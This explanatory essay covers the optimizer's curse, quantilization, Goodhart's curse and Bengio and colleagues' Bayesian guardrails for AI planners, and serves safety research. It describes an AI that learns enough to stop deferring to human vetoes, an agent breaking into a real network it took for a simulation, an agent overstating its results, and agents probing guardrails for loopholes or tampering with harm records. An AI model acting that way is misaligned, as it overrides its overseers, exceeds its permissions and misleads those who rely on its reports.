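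Organisations that fund charities face a similar problem, because some applicants write whatever they think the funder wants to read. Funders still evaluate proposals, but they also check references and ask experts. Supporters of the reflective argument agree that this is sensible when such applicants already exist, but they say that nobody designing a system from scratch would deliberately include applicants whose only aim was a high rating. A search algorithm that maximises predicted return closely resembles such an applicant, which suggests that planners using one need checks at least as careful as a funder's.

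### Softer optimisation and quantilization

Designers can build restraint into a planner instead of relying on it to reflect. The simplest way is satisficing, where the planner accepts any plan that scores above a fixed bar. This assumes that most plans above the bar are good. In the example with 2,000 plans, 50 of them misjudged, a bar of 3 for the agent's corrected estimates would typically admit only one or two plans, and more than 99% of admitted plans would be misjudged. Kwa and colleagues' theorems about thresholds show the same problem in general. When errors have heavy enough tails, raising the bar eventually leaves the agent with plans that are no better than average.

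Softer optimisation gives better-scoring plans a higher probability without always taking the best. It starts from a trusted distribution M, which might describe the plans that a competent person would propose. The planner then chooses its own probabilities Π to maximise

E_Π[score] − (1/β) · Σ Π(p) ln(Π(p) / M(p))

The second term is a charge for departing from M, and β sets how cheap departures are. The whole expression equals −(1/β) times the sum of Π(p) ln(Π(p) / (M(p) e^(β·score(p)))), plans p being the things summed over. This is largest when the probabilities are proportional to the quantity in the denominator:

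Π(p) ∝ M(p) · e^(β·score(p))

The planner is unlikely to pick a plan that M rarely proposes unless that plan scores much higher than the others. Suppose β is 1, ordinary plans score 10, and M proposes one badly overrated plan once in a million times. If the model gives that plan a score of 20, the planner picks it about 2% of the time. If the model gives it 30, the planner picks it 99.8% of the time, because a 20-point lead multiplies the plan's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Softer optimisation therefore protects against modest errors in unlikely plans, but not against enormous ones.

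One participant thought softer optimisation would weaken the usual arguments about dangerous search, because predictions of the distant future are so uncertain that a planner has little reason to prefer one extreme plan to another. A critic replied that if the planner's estimates for two options are far enough apart, softer optimisation makes almost the same choice as strict maximisation. Uncertainty therefore helps only if the planner has already used it to lower the extreme scores.

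Quantilization removes the dependence on the size of the error. The planner ranks plans by score, keeps those that make up the top fraction q of the trusted distribution, and samples from them in the same proportions as before. With q at 1%, it behaves roughly as if it had asked for a hundred proposals and carried out the best. Since it keeps a fraction q of the distribution, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

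Π(p) ≤ M(p) / q

The expected harm of any kind is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be if the planner sampled from M directly. If one in a million of the trusted proposals would be disastrous, a planner with q at 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing a disastrous one in each decision. This limit holds however much the model overrates the disastrous proposals.

The next table applies several rules to the 2,000 plans, with the trusted distribution giving each plan the same probability.

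| How the agent chooses | Chance of a misjudged plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate | 97% | 0.8 |
| At random from the top 1% | 39% | 1.3 |
| At random from the top 10% | 8% | 1.0 |
| At random from all plans | 2.5% | 0 |

The agent does best here with q at 1%, even though it then picks a misjudged plan far more often than with q at 10%. If the misjudged plans were ruinous instead of poor, the 10% rule would be better. Setting q well requires some idea of how common the errors are and how much harm they do. Critics in the debate described quantilization as an adjustable tradeoff between safety and ability rather than a solution.

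The guarantee also depends on the trusted distribution. Sampling uniformly from all possible movements of a robot would mostly produce twitching, and the top 1% might contain nothing useful. Copying human plans is a more sensible starting point, but then the planner will rarely find a good plan that people almost never think of. If q is 1%, a plan that M produces once in a million samples has at most a one in 10,000 chance of being chosen, whether it is brilliant or disastrous. Designers could keep updating the distribution towards plans that worked, but repeated updating is itself a search for high scores, and any errors in judging what worked will accumulate.

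Small risks also add up. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 for each decision, it is almost 10% over a thousand independent decisions. The limit grows much faster if the planner applies the rule separately to each step of a long plan. Choosing once from the top half of complete ten-step plans can at most double a plan's probability relative to the trusted distribution, while choosing from the top half at each of the ten steps can multiply it by up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

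### Scientific ability and self-knowledge

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, claims that any AI able to do science must already handle the optimizer's curse. A scientist has to choose among many hypotheses using limited data, and the one that fits best often does so partly by luck. An AI that always believed its best-looking result would waste time on false leads. By this reasoning, an AI that couldn't handle the curse would be too poor a researcher to be very capable, so the most capable systems are the least likely to have the problem.

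The claim is plausible for errors that research regularly exposes. A scientist can repeat an experiment, test a prediction on new data or let a rival try to refute it. But these methods check a hypothesis after it has been chosen, and an agent could become good at science by relying on them without being able to judge an untested idea. Such an agent would have no special protection against errors in a plan it had to act on without testing. Competence at science is therefore better evidence about how an agent will handle plans that resemble experiments than about how it will handle single, irreversible decisions.

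An agent might also develop useful technical skills before it develops this kind of self-knowledge. For example, a research agent that tries a hundred variations of a training method and reports the best score as the expected improvement will probably overstate the result.

A researcher aware of the optimizer's curse would rerun the winning variation and report the second result. An overstated write-up is a reason to doubt that an agent corrects for its own optimism, but the agent might also have reported carelessly, misunderstood its experiments or learned that people reward confident reports.

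A reflective agent also has to respond when evidence contradicts an assumption behind its plan. Suppose an agent in a security test is told that its surroundings are simulated, but a setup mistake has connected it to the internet. The agent may see signs that the systems it reaches are real and discount them because they conflict with its instructions.

That would be a failure of the kind of reflection the argument relies on, since an agent can't protect itself from a false belief if it explains away the evidence against it. But the belief would have come from the instructions, and a planner that considered only one plan could make the same mistake. An agent acting on such a belief would not by itself show that a search selected a plan because the agent's model overrated it.

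## What the evidence implies for arguments about AI risk

An AI has a reason to correct false beliefs that spoil its plans, but not to correct a goal that its designers got wrong. If they tell it to minimise the cost of a bridge and forget to say that the bridge should last, a sagging bridge still meets its goal, and more experience will only help it lower the cost further.

In Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky describes the difference using three quantities. V is what people really value. T is the target that designers formally give the AI, hoping that it means V. U is the AI's current estimate of T, which may be rough at first because the target can depend on facts the AI hasn't learned yet. For any outcome,

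U − V = (U − T) + (T − V)

Evidence shrinks the difference between U and T. It also tends to remove errors in the world model, which make the AI misjudge how well a plan will achieve its target. But the difference between T and V stays the same however much the AI learns, because it depends on what the designers wrote down.

### When learning removes a safeguard

Yudkowsky imagines designers who define human values by reference to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, so it is unsure what its target is. Since brains produce behaviour, it treats what people say and do as evidence, and it heeds their warning that killing the cat is bad. Later it scans a brain in molecular detail and works out exactly what the definition implies, which is that it should feed people heroin. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows everything about brains that its target requires, so it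 learns nothing new from the shouting.

The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's uncertainty at first kept it from exploiting the error. Suppose the heroin plan is worth −100 to people, and the young AI thinks the plan is equally likely to score 100 or −100 on its target. The expected score is zero, so the AI prefers an ordinary plan worth 20 on both measures. After the scan, it is sure the heroin plan scores 100 and switches to it. Learning has therefore lowered the value to people from 20 to −100 while raising the AI's score from 20 to 100.

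An AI's willingness to let people switch it off can disappear in the same way. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 by its target and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that people can tell which it is. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, while letting people veto the plan is worth 6, so the AI defers to them. If it becomes 99% sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.9. If people then mistakenly veto even one good plan in 20, the AI does better by ignoring them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this objection to relying on an AI's uncertainty about its goal. Such an AI does even better by observing people to learn its target, and after that it has no reason to defer.

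Designers might try to keep the AI permanently uncertain about its target. Yudkowsky replies that if no evidence can settle what the target is, shouting "stop" can't count as evidence. Designers could instead make the AI very averse to risk across a wide range of possible targets. But an AI cautious enough never to underestimate the gap between T and V might never act at all. Its programmers would then be tempted to turn the caution off in cases that seem safe, and a search could exploit any flaw in how they defined those cases.

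### Would an advanced AI's bad plans simply fail?

If planners exploit errors in their world models, an AI might favor a dangerous plan that would fail completely in practice. Some experiments show such failures, including one in which Yu and colleagues trained a four-legged robot without a penalty for uncertainty. But with the penalty, the robot did better than anything in its training data, so learned models can support plans that work. An overrated plan may also still achieve most of the AI's goal.

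A plan that fails can also do a lot of damage. If an AI tries to run a chemical plant more cheaply and the reactor explodes, its plan has failed, but the explosion can still hurt people nearby. Sometimes the false belief itself makes the plan harmful, as when an agent mistakes a real computer network for a simulation and successfully breaks into it.

Exploiting errors in its world model would make an advanced AI harmless only if the errors were worst for dangerous plans, those plans failed before they hurt anyone, and the AI didn't learn from the attempt. The errors are probably large for plans to do something unprecedented, such as taking control of a country, because there is so little relevant data. Fraud and computer intrusion are much better documented, and an AI can practise parts of them. Among harmful plans, an AI that tracked its uncertainty well would tend to choose those made up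 of familiar steps, because they are the most likely to work.

### From flawed models to flawed goals

Many arguments about AI risk concern goals, and the experiments support part of the analogy between those arguments and model exploitation. A search for high values of a learned function tends to find places where the function is too high. Sims and colleagues saw this happen with value networks even when the world model was perfect. A reward model is also a learned function, so a search against a fixed one will probably find its errors too.

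How much harm this does depends on what the highest-scoring outcomes are like. In an example from Yudkowsky's article, an AI trained to maximise smiles as a stand-in for happiness might make vast numbers of microscopic smiley faces, which contain no happiness. But an AI that maximised real happiness would also increase the number of smiles, though only to a tiny fraction of the number possible. So maximising one of two related quantities can ruin the other or improve it, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

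The argument from flawed models to flawed goals therefore works only if people would hate the outcomes that score highest on the AI's target and the AI can reach those outcomes. The AI must also pursue the target itself, rather than treat it as evidence of what its designers meant.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows formally how to rewrite a case of model exploitation as reward hacking, but in practice one problem can occur without the other. An agent with a perfect world model has no errors to exploit but can still pursue a bad goal, probably more effectively than an agent whose model has errors. So finding that advanced planners don't exploit their models would be only weak evidence that their goals are safe. Some failures are hard to classify as one problem or the other, such as when an agent earns high rewards in training but pursues an unintended goal afterwards. *Imperfect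 World Models are Exploitable* suggests viewing this as exploitation of the training environment, which is in effect a model of the world where the agent will be used.

### What better uncertainty estimates protect against

NEUBAY's scores rose as its ensemble grew, and the method closest to an exact posterior was the hardest to fool with Feng and colleagues' altered digits. These results suggest that better uncertainty estimates make plans more reliable. That means fewer accidents if an AI has a good goal, but an AI with a harmful goal would benefit just as much. It would drop the schemes that were likely to fail, test the others on a small scale and wait to act until it was confident.

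Better uncertainty estimates make an AI safe only if the AI is uncertain about the right thing. Yudkowsky describes the hope that an AI's uncertainty about its target will be a good stand-in for the real gap between the utility function it optimizes and what people value. A wide search will find two kinds of exceptions. In some cases the AI underestimates how uncertain it should be about its target, and in others it is rightly certain about the target, but the target differs from what people value. Better calibration helps only with the first kind, and the second will become more common as the AI learns.

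### Confident mistakes that nobody can undo

An AI whose goal is exactly right could still do irreversible harm by acting on a confident mistake before it learns better. The experiments support the concern about confident mistakes. Ensembles can agree on a wrong answer, and Bayesian networks can be more certain about doctored images than about real ones. The robot benchmarks don't test for irreversible harm, because a simulated robot restarts after it falls over. The evidence about irreversible loss comes from theory, such as Cohen and colleagues' proof about agents that never stop exploring.

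The argument also requires that the AI control something whose failure is permanent, and that nobody catch the mistake in a smaller trial. Both conditions depend on how people use the AI as well as on how it plans. Even a small risk per decision adds up over many decisions. Copies of one AI also share a world model, so they might all make the same mistake before any of them could report the result.

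People make confident mistakes too, so the argument shows a special danger from AI only if AI systems act faster than people, on a larger scale, or with less review. That seems likely for many of the uses companies have in mind, but experiments with walking robots can't establish it.

### From simulated robots to advanced agents

In most experiments on model exploitation, an agent controls a few joints for up to 1,000 steps and tries to raise a single score. In offline tests, it also has to work from a fixed dataset. An advanced agent could gather more data where its model was weak, run an experiment before committing to a plan, and look up what others had found. It could also replace its whole way of modelling a problem instead of adjusting a network's parameters. A fixed dataset rules out most of these remedies, so offline benchmarks probably exaggerate how badly a capable agent would be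 misled by its model's errors in an ordinary, repeatable task.

General knowledge should also help. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, point out that the equations of physics are short, so in principle relatively few well-chosen experiments could identify them. A robot that knew mechanics could predict that a very long stride is unstable without needing thousands of recorded falls.

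But knowing the rules isn't enough to work out their consequences. Bengio and colleagues themselves give the example of the board game Go, whose rules fit on one page of code. Strong play still takes a large neural network, because nobody can compute the best move exactly. An agent with perfect knowledge of physics would still have to estimate how a new drug affects the body, and a search could exploit the errors in that estimate.

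Other differences suggest that the benchmarks understate how much an advanced planner would exploit its model's errors. An advanced agent has far more options than a simple robot and may plan over months, so it has more chances to find a plan that its model overrates, and small errors have longer to build up. The real world is more complicated than a physics simulator, which makes it less likely that any of the agent's models is correct. Researchers have usually tuned their planners' settings in the same environment where they tested them, which is impossible for a decision that happens only once.

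Real environments also contain people, who, unlike the floor under a hopping robot, change their behaviour in response to a plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares model exploitation with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that a policy based on an estimated model of the economy can fail because people adapt to it. An AI that learned from past prices might predict a large profit from a trading strategy that stops working as soon as other traders notice it.

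Greater capability improves an agent's world model and widens its search, and no benchmark shows which effect is larger for an agent far more capable than today's planners. The experiments are therefore better evidence that particular mechanisms exist than of how often they would cause trouble.

### Putting a bound on the chance of harm

Some safety proposals use calibrated uncertainty to estimate harm separately from success. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated chance of harm is above a threshold. The obvious estimate is the average over all theories of the world, weighted by their posterior probabilities. But if the true theory has little weight, the average can be low even when the action is dangerous. If one of the theories is true, the highest estimate from any of them is never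 too low, but a single implausible theory that predicts harm from every action could then block them all.

Their compromise uses only the more plausible theories. It ranks all the theories by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. The table gives an invented example with four theories.

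| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm | Kept if α is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | 1 |
| B | 25% | 2% | 0.29 |
| C | 10% | 30% | 0.105 |
| D | 5% | 90% | 0.05 |

The average chance of harm here is 8%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 10% threshold would allow the action. With α at 0.1, theory C is included and the bound is 30%, so a guardrail that used the bound would block it. With α at 0.2, only theories A and B remain and the bound is 2%, which is lower than the average. The method is therefore cautious only if α is small enough.

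Bengio and colleagues prove how small it has to be. The true theory's posterior can fall through bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never drops below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that, the true theory always stays on the list, and the bound is never too low:

α < δ · P(true theory)

The experiment had 1,024 possible patterns of reward, all equally likely at the start. A 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005, which is low enough for some very improbable theories to block an action. A realistic prior would spread probability over vastly more theories, so α would have to be correspondingly smaller.

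The experiment used ten slot machines that exploded if a payout was too high, so the agent's reward conflicted with its safety. Each of the 10,000 episodes lasted up to 25 plays. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the plain average. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when its threshold was 10%, because a 10% risk on each of 25 plays gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

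This was a favourable test because the true theory was always among the 1,024. The agent also chose machines by their expected reward and made no attempt to get around the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. Like the world model, that estimate is a learned function whose errors a search can exploit. Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand. It will almost certainly stop an agent that proposes a single harmful action, but an agent that tries a thousand different versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent.

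The method deals better with an ambiguity that more data can't resolve. "Harm has occurred" and "the records show that harm has occurred" predict the same observations as long as the records are accurate, so an AI can't learn from the data which one its designers meant. If α is small enough, both theories stay on the list. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail blocks the first attempt to tamper. Unlike the young AI's uncertainty about brains, this uncertainty doesn't shrink with ordinary learning. But the method protects people only if the theory about real harm is on the list from the start.

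### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI without goals. Their planned system, Scientist AI, would have a world model that generates theories to explain its data and a neural network that answers questions by averaging over those theories. It could help researchers understand the world and serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. They accept that optimising against a single overconfident model can turn up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. To avoid this, they would keep every plausible theory, including every plausible reading of a safety instruction, and reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible reading.

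Bengio and colleagues expect such a system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution, the correct Bayesian answer. More computing power reduces approximation errors, but it doesn't correct a bad prior, and the system might still never find the right theory. The paper compares the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter, with no guarantee of finding them all. Starting from every theory that human scientists have proposed would keep the system from overlooking those, but it wouldn't solve the problem of a plan that depends on an effect nobody has described.

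Critics of the proposal argue that it draws too sharp a line between predictors and agents, because a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone plays the move it rates highest. Defenders reply that an honest predictor gives the same answer however people intend to use it, whereas an agent chooses its outputs to bring about some outcome. This difference is real and removes one reason for the system to mislead its users. But a user who asks for ratings of a million plans and carries out the highest-rated one is running a search, so the optimizer's curse applies even if the predictor has no goals.

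Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden aims. Training would never reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The argument covers harms that would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, or by a very large amount. It gives the bound

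chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R

Before training begins, some share of the predictors at each level of training error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, since errors rarely combine by accident to support a complicated plot, but they don't measure either one.

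This argument is about deception and does not address most of the problem of confident mistakes. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest errors that come from too little data or computing power. They also measure danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the true state of the world, and treat as a separate question whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. They require at least one of the possible theories to be correct, and defend this by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. That makes it plausible that the list includes a correct theory, but the prior strongly favours short theories, so a long one starts with a tiny probability.

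Even if the predictor's mistakes are scattered at random, an agent behind the guardrail might also use a strong search to combine them, assembling a plan from steps whose danger the predictor underestimates. The paper's bound doesn't rule this out, because the paper doesn't cover hostile queries or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor.

Designers would still have to define harm, which brings back the gap between T and V. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purpose, because it affects only the guardrail and not what the predictor learns. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the safe choice, which would be wrong if the answer were an urgent flood warning.

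*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also includes independent verification. The system would allow an action, ask for more checks or human approval, or switch to a safer fallback, depending on the predicted risk. The extra checks help more when they make different mistakes. If an agent and its guardrail each independently miss one harmful plan in a hundred, only one in 10,000 gets past both. If they learned from the same data and miss the same plans, one in a hundred still gets past both.
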